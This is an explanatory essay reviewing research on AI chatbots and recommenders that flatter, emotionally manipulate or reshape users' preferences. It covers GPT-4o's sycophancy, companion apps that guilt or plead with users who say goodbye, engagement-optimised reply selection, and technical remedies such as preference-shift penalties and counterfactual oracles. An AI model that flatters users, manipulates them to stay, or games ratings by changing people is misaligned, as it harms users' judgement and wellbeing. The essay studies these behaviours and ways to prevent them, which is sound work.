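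The results of pre-launch tests were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy toward ordinary users. The standard tests in Williams and colleagues' experiments had a similar gap.

Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI.

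OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over issues such as deception or a flawed personality, even when users in A/B tests like the model. These checks might catch a flattering model, but they don't stop training from producing one. OpenAI also said it would refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy.

None of this establishes what the flattery did to people, because OpenAI didn't report whether it changed what they believed or did.

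### Choosing the replies that keep people talking

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, had adopted a more explicit engagement objective two years earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company started with a chatbot fine-tuned on novels and other literature, then trained a second model on logged conversations to predict how users would react to a reply. At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the user the one with the best predicted reaction.

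The company tried different definitions of a good reaction on new users for 30 days. Compared with a chatbot that had no second model, the results were:

| Reaction the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

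In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. Selecting replies that people didn't reject improved retention twice as much as selecting replies that kept people talking, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from better replies. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer when a chatbot captivates them. They didn't measure whether the chatbot became more manipulative or whether its users were better or worse off, so a gripping story and a guilt trip would have counted equally if both got a response.

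The method also limited what the system could learn, because the app could choose only among replies that the underlying model would have written anyway. Novels contain many characters who beg a lover not to leave, so the model could write such a plea by imitation and the engagement score could then select it, in which case both imitation and training would be responsible. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain both models repeatedly on the latest conversations, which would let the chatbot learn to write more of whatever scored well.

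### Companions that resist a goodbye

Popular companion apps often try to stop users from leaving when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

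De Freitas and colleagues found such replies to 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The reported average of 37% leaves out Flourish; with it, the average would be 31%. Users also often leave without saying goodbye. Only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in the chat logs the researchers examined contained one.

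To find out whether the tactics work, they paid 1,161 people to chat with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies and could either leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100:

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app |
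|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hook: the companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: it complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleading: it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

People sent about 16 times as many messages after the hook as after the neutral reply, but the ratio is this large mainly because they sent almost none after the neutral reply. The hook kept them chatting for 82 seconds longer. Participants also left because the experiment told them to, so they didn't have to give up anything they needed to do, such as sleep, to keep chatting.

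Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, but people didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite to the software. A companion that uses people's politeness to keep them replying bypasses their judgement, although the harm in this experiment was slight.

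De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning. Their figures give some reason to doubt that strong optimisation for engagement is the main cause. A system rewarded for engagement should favour the hook, which kept people longest and didn't make them want to quit. Yet hooks made up only 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit, while pleading and restraint, which put people off, made up about a third. Chai had selected replies for engagement in the past, but its rate of manipulation was the lowest apart from Flourish's. Its system may have changed since 2023, and the experiment tested only one message per tactic, but the pattern looks more like imitation of clingy characters than a strategy tuned for engagement. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, which shows that companions don't have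 to behave this way, though the reason could be its instructions, its training or both.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions kept asking follow-up questions, demanded reassurance and acted jealous. One woman had second thoughts about deleting an app after her companion's emotional farewell.

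Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their evidence comes entirely from the users' side, though, and their examples point to several causes:

- One companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave it. It was a user-made character based on a mentally ill character in a book, so imitation is the likeliest explanation.
- Another sent notifications asking a woman why she was with her boyfriend instead. The model may have improvised the jealousy, but someone must have built the feature that sends unprompted messages.
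- A third would block its user during arguments, and she ran through her free messages trying to win it back. Designers chose the message limit, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the quarrels were scripted, imitated or learned because they brought in money.

Sixteen volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, can't establish how common any of this is.

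People may also keep returning because they have nowhere better to go. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several couldn't afford therapy, and some didn't want to burden their friends. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations without noticing. They often worried about becoming dependent but kept using the chatbots. A reward for their return visits, like Kuaishou's retention measure, wouldn't distinguish between users being helped and users becoming dependent.

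### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven chatbot models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not describe current ones.

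Imitation alone doesn't explain this well, because a model that only copied human advice should endorse people about as often as humans do. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training on users' immediate satisfaction is part of the cause. What happened with GPT-4o makes that plausible, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training. Companies also instruct their chatbots to be supportive, which could have a similar effect.

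They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such answers affect users. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the agreeable version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got the disagreeable one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read advice about imagined disputes. In one of those experiments, telling people the advice came from a human instead of an AI made no significant difference to either judgement.

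The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The conflicts were ambiguous, so some people whose chatbot disagreed with them may have been right. Comparing the flattering chatbot with one that weighed both sides would probably have shown a smaller gap. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone later apologised.

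People also preferred the agreeable chatbot, and this result matters more for training. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users reward harmful encouragement, but in these experiments real people rewarded advice that made them less willing to mend a relationship. Participants described the agreeable chatbot as fair or objective about as often as the other one, so many apparently didn't notice that it was slanted. However, the other chatbot kept telling them they were wrong, and an honest, tactful adviser might have scored as well as the agreeable one.

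As with GPT-4o, flattery can win these ratings without changing anyone, so a user's growing certainty may be only a side effect. Changing her would help the chatbot earn higher ratings only if it raised the ratings she gave later, perhaps because she had come to rely on a chatbot that always took her side. A single conversation can't test this. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, the condition people were assigned to had no significant effect. According to a summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026), people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but loneliness could easily have caused the heavier use.

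### How strong is a chatbot's influence?

Training can reward a system for influencing people only if its influence works, and AI is very persuasive in open debate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers, winners of an online persuasion tournament and world-championship debaters in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive than the experts even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

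The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This makes it less likely that the systems were exploiting hidden weaknesses in each person's psychology. Much of the measured effect also might not count as manipulation, since people can weigh the facts and arguments they are given, provided these are accurate and fairly chosen.

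Covert persuasion was far less effective than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open conversation in a survey experiment.

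If opinions followed a bell curve and the public were evenly split, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in one direction would move about 1.4% of people from one side to the other, and a shift of 0.36 would move about 14%. The smaller shift could still decide a close referendum if a very popular chatbot pushed everyone the same way, but it is small for eight weeks of effort.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rarely persuasive conversations with chatbots arise naturally, since chatbots do persuade people once such a conversation begins. The numbers fit this explanation. If one participant in ten had a conversation as effective as the open one and the rest had none, the average effect would be about 0.036.

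This result is reassuring about companies that want to slip political messages into everyday chats, but less so about manipulation that a chatbot learns from ratings or engagement, which doesn't depend on a particular topic coming up. A user who asks whether she was right to shout at her sister, for example, has already given the chatbot a chance to get a better rating by flattering her. The chatbot in the experiment also followed a fixed instruction, so it didn't learn from its failures. And a chatbot trained on approval would be unlikely to learn to argue against its users' politics, since agreeing with them would probably get better ratings.

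As in the experiments on feeds, a small average effect could hide large effects on a few people. Effects on opinions about a basic income are a poor guide to how someone who is lonely, delusional or trying to stay sober would respond to encouragement from a chatbot. To measure that risk, researchers would have to follow vulnerable users specifically and track their behavior as well as their opinions.

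## If a system changes what people want, whose wants should it serve?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Whether the assistant refuses or orders the burger, it overrides something she wanted.

Carroll and colleagues, who also tell the story of Bob and the conspiracy theories, give a second version in which training has rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She now endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified. To correct the assistant's objective, an engineer has to decide which of her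 two judgments should count.

### Putting the person inside the model

Standard reinforcement learning treats what people want as a fixed reward function, which gives the same step the same score whenever it happens. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person in a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how she judges the system's behaviour. The system takes an action a, and the world and the person then move to new states with probabilities that depend on s, θ and a. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.

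Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state of the world. It covers every possible step, including those that happen when the person is in a different frame of mind. The Alice who made the plan therefore has a view on what the assistant should do when she is hungry, and the hungry Alice has a view on the plan. A policy is best by the standards of θ if it maximises

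E[Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

with the sum running over all H steps. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every θ the person might come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his original self would always want the system to leave him alone, and the conspiracy theorist would always want more conspiracy theories.

### Eight ways to choose

Training needs a single score, so someone has to settle the ambiguity. The paper compares eight objectives that do this in different ways:

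| Objective | Whose ratings count | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | For each step, the person as she is at that step | She is the one living through it |
| Final reward | For every step, the person as she is at the end | People often judge better in hindsight |
| Initial reward | For every step, the person as she was at the start | Changing her ratings earns nothing |
| Natural-shift reward | For each step, the selves she might have had by then without the system, weighted by how likely each was | It allows for changes that would have happened anyway |
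| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but her cognitive state must evolve as it would have without the system | It rules out influence altogether |
| Myopic reward | For the next step only, the person as she is now | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change her |
| Privileged reward | For every step, one self that the designer has picked | It serves her best self, if the designer knows which that is |
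| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | No self is worse off because the system exists |

Recommenders that add up clicks roughly maximise real-time reward. A system with this objective can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it can also override a preference that all of a person's selves share. In one example, the original self gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and the changed self gives 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self scores both options higher. Carroll and colleagues consider that the changed self may really be happier, but still think the system should respect a choice on which both selves agree.

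The final reward objective gives a system even more freedom, since it ignores what the person wanted earlier. Judged by what Bob wants afterwards, showing him a single conspiracy theory scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, so the system has an incentive to influence him even over one step. The paper likens reinforcement learning from human feedback to this objective, because raters judge an answer only after it has had a chance to influence them. The comparison is loose, since a rater who spends three minutes on an answer probably keeps the same values. But θ also includes beliefs, so deceiving a rater counts as changing θ in this model.

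### Why the original self can't simply decide

A system that optimizes initial reward, serving only the wants a person started with, can trap them in a life they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate the life. An assistant that serves only his original wants will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then rate every step at −10. Its objective gives it no incentive to change his wants, but becoming a poet changes them anyway.

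The same objective can lock in a person's state of mind. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wants, it would keep him that way, and if he recovered by chance, it would try to make him one again. Asking him again every few months what he wants wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its client's wants on the first day could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

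A system may also lock people into their current values without pressuring them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) favours models that adapt to each user, but warns that such models could make people so comfortable with their current values that they never consider others. On this view, autonomy includes the ability to change what one wants, and people often do so because something has challenged them.

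Natural-shift reward allows the standard to move away from the person's original wants, but only as far as those wants would have changed without the system. Without an assistant, Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so this objective also pushes him into it. If a patient would have stayed depressed without treatment, the standard for judging the treatment would be what they want while depressed. Constrained real-time reward avoids Derek's misfortune by forbidding the change in his wants, but it would also forbid successful therapy, because that changes a patient's wants too. In most of the paper's examples it permits only inaction. Myopic reward has the weaknesses of short-term objectives, such as favouring clickbait.

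Privileged reward depends on the designer picking the right self. One candidate is the self who knows all the relevant facts, which would resolve Bob's case if the theories are false. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a well-informed person's values can still change, through drift, choice or transformation, and that a designer would then need a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Even picking the right self doesn't guarantee a good result, since a designer who privileged Derek's ambition would make him a poet but leave him miserable.

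### What if every self has to agree?

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, takes account of all of a person's possible selves instead of choosing one to serve. It first discards any policy that some possible self rates below inaction. From the rest, it chooses a policy to which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. This permits influence in some cases. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the system may encourage either career.

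Such agreement is probably rare. Inaction always passes the test, and it is the only option that passes for Bob. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this makes the idea trivial. That goes too far, given Taylor's case, but the objection is serious for therapy, which fails the test if even one possible self would rather be left alone.

Unanimity isn't always reassuring either. In another of the paper's examples, which Carroll and colleagues admit is a little implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because each of his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one, though none of them separately judges whether a machine should frighten him into it.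 Yet his rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5, since he now worries and still misses his target. The paper marks this outcome as hard to assess.

All eight objectives share a deeper problem, which is that they can't distinguish between people whose ratings are the same. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would energise her. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but she does once she is energised. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the ratings can do both.

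The numbers seem to leave out what matters, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true or whether Diana hired the trainer, and the paper accepts that the result depends partly on an incomplete description. But a general-purpose assistant would have to get such facts right in situations nobody had listed beforehand. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wants should take priority.

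### Wants about one's own wants

In the dynamic-reward model, each self can rate what happens, but none can directly rate a change from one self to another. Alice's first request was partly about such a change, because she expected to want junk food and didn't want that desire to prevail.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that engineers can't separate welcome changes from manipulative ones without knowing people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A film someone enjoys is a guilty pleasure if she wishes she didn't enjoy it, and what they call a righteous pleasure if she is glad she does. A recommender that only has data on clicks could easily treat the two alike.

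People also have wants about their future tastes. Someone who dislikes mushrooms might wish they liked them. People also care how their tastes change, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call a preference-change preference. A man might be happy to become a vegetarian after reading the arguments but object if a feed brought about the same change by quietly hiding every recipe with meat in it.

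Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item will change someone and ask that person before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The recommender could also show people the preferences it has inferred, so that a user who had watched a few 1970s musicals could say that they didn't reflect her taste.

This works well for much of therapy. A man who sees a therapist about his drinking usually wants to stop wanting to drink, so a chatbot that helped him would be serving his wants, even on evenings when he didn't want the help. It works less well for someone who thinks his drinking is fine. It also works less well in education, where a pupil who finds algebra dull may have no wish to enjoy it. Teachers and students often can't predict how a book will change the student's tastes, and consent to a change that neither can describe means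 little.

Ashton and Franklin concede the more basic problem that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their approval. They think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, but nobody knows how hard they would be to change. The assistant that soothed Alice may have done this. She no longer wishes that she wanted to eat well, so asking about her meta-preferences now would give the same answer as asking what she wants for lunch.

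### Limits on the influence itself

Another answer is to restrict how a system may influence people, without deciding what they should end up wanting. Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five kinds of limits.

The most concrete is a budget for influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the person's expected preferences at step t under the system and under some baseline. The system must satisfy

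Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

where B caps the total change and δ_max caps the change at any one step. A second limit says that errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences must not be expected to grow. This would catch the person who keeps you off a plane by describing real crashes, if the stories left you overestimating the danger. The other limits require a person's urges, goals and values not to conflict too much, require her to endorse the whole process afterwards, and favour keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

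Alice's assistant would pass some of these easily. Soothing her removes the conflict between her appetite and her goals, which makes her more coherent. It would also pass Kanwal and Tran's test, because they ask the person as she is at the end, and by then she endorses the result. Final reward has the same weakness. The limit on false beliefs would stop the assistant if it had led her to underestimate the risk to her health. If it had instead told her the truth and persuaded her to care more about pleasure, that limit wouldn't apply, and the main protection left would be the budget, which nobody knows how to set.

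The budget also measures how far someone changes regardless of the cause, and a gifted teacher and a cult might shift a student's values equally far. For education, Kanwal and Tran sensibly suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of no tutor, but an AI tutor much better than the human one could then exceed the limit because it teaches well. They also accept that leaving people alone is an unsuitable baseline for addiction, where intervening may preserve a person's agency. Under their framework, designers choose the baselines and budgets, and so determine which changes count as acceptable.

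A purer test of process, used in Klenk's account of manipulation, is whether the influence gives people reasons. Most good teaching passes this test. But a therapist who treats a fear of spiders by gradually bringing a spider closer isn't offering an argument, and the treatment seems legitimate mainly because the patient agreed to it. So for therapy, a test of process probably also needs to include consent.

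### A duty of loyalty

Trustees raise a related problem because they control things that matter to people who can't easily check on them. The law treats trustees as fiduciaries, who must act in those people's interest. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies running assistants that people use over weeks or months should count as fiduciaries too. Such a company controls the assistant's behaviour and memory, its users can't inspect the training, and it designs the assistant to seem to be acting for them. Lange concludes that the company owes its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

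A duty of loyalty forbids the company from putting its interest in engagement ahead of its users' interests, whether or not users are harmed. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from is in breach even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on her judgement. Similarly, a company that trains an assistant to bring people back has a conflict of interest, even if no one can show that the assistant has changed anybody. This is an advantage because it is hard to find out whether a deployed system has learned to manipulate people.

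Lange accepts some measures of users' reactions, since loyalty requires training on signals that track users' benefit. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect proxy for that benefit, so relying on them is first a question of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the scores are misleading and doesn't fix them because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue directly create a conflict of interest. The company must then eliminate the conflict, neutralise it (for example, by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those who design training) or stop the activity. Neutralising it is harder than in finance, where an adviser's commission is separate from her advice, because an engagement measure may be part of what the assistant learns to maximise.

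The duty of good faith limits the company's power to impose its own idea of what is good for people. Suppose it updates an assistant to push back on requests more often, expects to lose engagement, and announces the change in advance. Lange still considers this a breach if users never authorised it, even if the company is right about what is good for them. But Lange also considers flattery a breach of candour, so a company that makes its assistant less agreeable might be fulfilling its duty of candour or violating its duty of good faith, depending on its reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

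The proposal suits therapy fairly well. A therapist who prolongs treatment for the fees is disloyal even if her client enjoys the sessions, and a company that did the same with a chatbot would be too. A company acting in good faith can still choose the chatbot's original design, so it may offer one that challenges people, as long as that is what they sign up for. Schoolchildren are a harder case because adults usually choose their software, and Lange leaves involuntary use unresolved.

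The proposal also excludes digital platforms in general, so it wouldn't cover most feeds. Legal scholars have argued over a broader version that would make online services fiduciaries for their users. Khan and Pozen objected that the conflict of interest is built into such companies, that courts couldn't enforce the duty at that scale, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Lange's narrower version answers the first objection only if companies can separate engagement from training.

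Loyalty to Alice means that the assistant mustn't let the company's revenue influence whether she gets the burger. But loyalty doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow her earlier rule or her present request, because they reflect different views of her interests. The assistant could have asked her at the outset how she would be allowed to cancel the rule. If she had chosen a day's delay, it could refuse the burger tonight and let her ask again tomorrow, without deciding which wish was the real one. The delay would protect her from a passing craving, but not from an assistant that had spent the previous month talking her out of caring about her health.

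## Can the objective or the training be changed so that manipulation does not pay?

Engineers can reduce a system's incentive to change people, and several methods for this work in simulation. Outside simulation, each method needs something hard to get, such as a reliable model of how people's tastes change or a judge that the system can't influence. Shorter time horizons, context swapping and filtered training data help in some situations and fail in others, so researchers have also tried changing what the system is scored on.

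### Penalising changes in taste

One remedy is to penalize a system for changing people. In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues propose testing for such changes before a recommender reaches any users. They train a model on logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a user's current tastes, and they predict her next choice from that estimate using an assumed rule about how tastes lead to choices. To test a new recommender, an engineer lets it serve simulated users, adds each simulated choice to the user's history, and repeats.

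The engineer then compares the resulting tastes with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. If u_t stands for a user's tastes at step t, x_t for the item she picks, and x_t·u_t for her engagement with it, the distance from a safe shift is

D = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe]

This measures how much more she engages with her chosen items than she would if her tastes had followed the safe path. Carroll and colleagues use two safe paths. In one she keeps her original tastes, u₀. In the other her tastes change as they would if she had been using a recommender that picked items at random, which they call her "natural" preference shift. The new recommender maximises

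E[x_t·u_t + ν₁(x_t·u₀) + ν₂(x_t·u_t^random)]

added up over all steps. Giving points for items that suit the safe tastes has the same effect as penalising the distance from them.

The reader who clicks on six in ten recipes would click on eight in ten political posts, up from three in ten, if the site showed her enough of them. Suppose random recommendations would not change her tastes and both weights are 1. Once she has changed, each political post scores 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.4. If the site had not changed her, each recipe would have scored 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, so changing her lowers the score. With weights of 0.25, the scores would be 0.95 and 0.9, and a system that looked far enough ahead would change her.

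Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who made more predictable choices when they had certain tastes, which made those tastes profitable. Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender moved users a long way from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region. The table gives total engagement over ten steps, judged by three sets of tastes:

| Tastes used to judge the chosen items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Far-sighted, penalty |
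|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Their "natural" tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

For the far-sighted recommender, the penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. But the recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the rise is better evidence that the training worked than that users were better off. Engagement, the first row, fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which Carroll and colleagues call "slightly lower". This leaves the company with less engagement than it would get from a short-sighted recommender with no penalty. With the penalty, the items that users picked also suited their original tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

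Those figures come from training and testing on the true rules of the simulation, which no company would have for real people. When the researchers trained recommenders on their learned model instead, the penalised one still did almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52. But the learned model overestimated the sum for the harmful, unpenalised recommender, putting it at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. It ranked the two correctly, which may be enough for choosing between them, but an auditor who relied on it would have underestimated the damage.

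The "natural" baseline is the weakest part of the proposal. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a user with someone who could see and take in everything on the platform and fully control how her own tastes developed. No such person exists, so they use a random feed instead. But a random feed changes people too. In their simulation, it moved users' tastes in roughly the opposite direction from the engagement-driven recommenders. It also depends on what is on the platform, so if a third of a site's videos promoted conspiracy theories, a "natural" viewer would see many of them.

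The method also penalises any change that isn't on the designers' list, even a beneficial one. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They also acknowledge that they built the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that a recommender on a real platform might not be able to.

### Ignoring the route through people

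A penalty gives a system an incentive to keep people's tastes as they are. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove any incentive to change or preserve them. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for an engineer to rank them at all.

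Their objective scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. With a for the action, ā for the default and Z for the delicate part, the score is

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is the ordinary reward and Z_ā is the value Z would have had under the default. In the diagram of the recommender's incentives, this cuts the arrow from posts to opinions. The objective that Everitt and colleagues suggested, which scores clicks using the user's original opinions, is the special case in which Z stays fixed.

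Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a man is standing in it, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes him. A robot with the path-specific objective gets no credit for moving him, so it goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short way. A recommender built like this would adapt if a reader's friends got her interested in politics, but would earn nothing by getting her interested itself.

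They tested the method on the simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They protected readers' tastes but not their loyalty, because they thought it fair for a site to build loyalty with good service. In the outer loop, they scored each recommender as if it had not affected anyone's tastes. Over 100 runs, tastes drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

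Tastes still drifted, though. The simulation makes readers like whatever they see a little more, so even a recommender that chose stories at random changed their tastes. Removing the incentive only stops the system from picking a story because of what it will do to the reader. If the story a reader would most enjoy today also happens to radicalise her, the system will still show it to her and radicalise her as a side effect. The recommender called the Oracle pushed its simulated users' tastes to extremes in this way.

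For this reason Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, that the delicate part must be "stable", meaning unlikely to be harmed by accident. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the feed shifted opinions on current issues in seven weeks and nobody has shown that it was optimized to do so. Farquhar and colleagues also say that a single bad outcome can disprove stability, but nobody knows how to prove it.

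Making a system ignore an effect on people can also remove a reason for it to treat them well. A site optimized for long-term clicks avoids clickbait only because readers who lose trust in it click less. If engineers made it ignore its effect on readers' trust as well as on their tastes, it would no longer have that reason to avoid clickbait. Designers therefore have to decide which parts of a person the system may try to affect, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

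The objective is also hard to apply in practice. Nobody can show a reader political posts for a month and then observe how she would have clicked if her tastes hadn't changed. Beyond a single step, experiments can't in general measure the quantity the objective depends on, so engineers must rely on a simulator or on assumptions about how people work.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody has read

A forecaster can avoid the problem of influence if its score comes only from cases in which it had none. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, design a "counterfactual oracle" on this principle. Most of the time the oracle answers a question, receives a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic judge later compares it with what happened. The reward is

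R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F the true value, S a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. Since no one has read the answers that count, the oracle can't raise its score by influencing anyone. Its best answer is the value it expects F to have if the answer stays hidden.

Suppose a concert would have a 40% chance of selling out if the website published no forecast. A counterfactual oracle would report 40%. When fans read that, the chance would rise to 50%, by the concert's formula (0.3 + 0.5r, where r is the reported chance). The oracle's forecast is therefore accurate if it isn't published, but too low once people read it.

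Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, a company made its normal profit. If investors saw the forecast, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly. For a company with a normal profit of 6, it would therefore predict 6, but publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to be correct.

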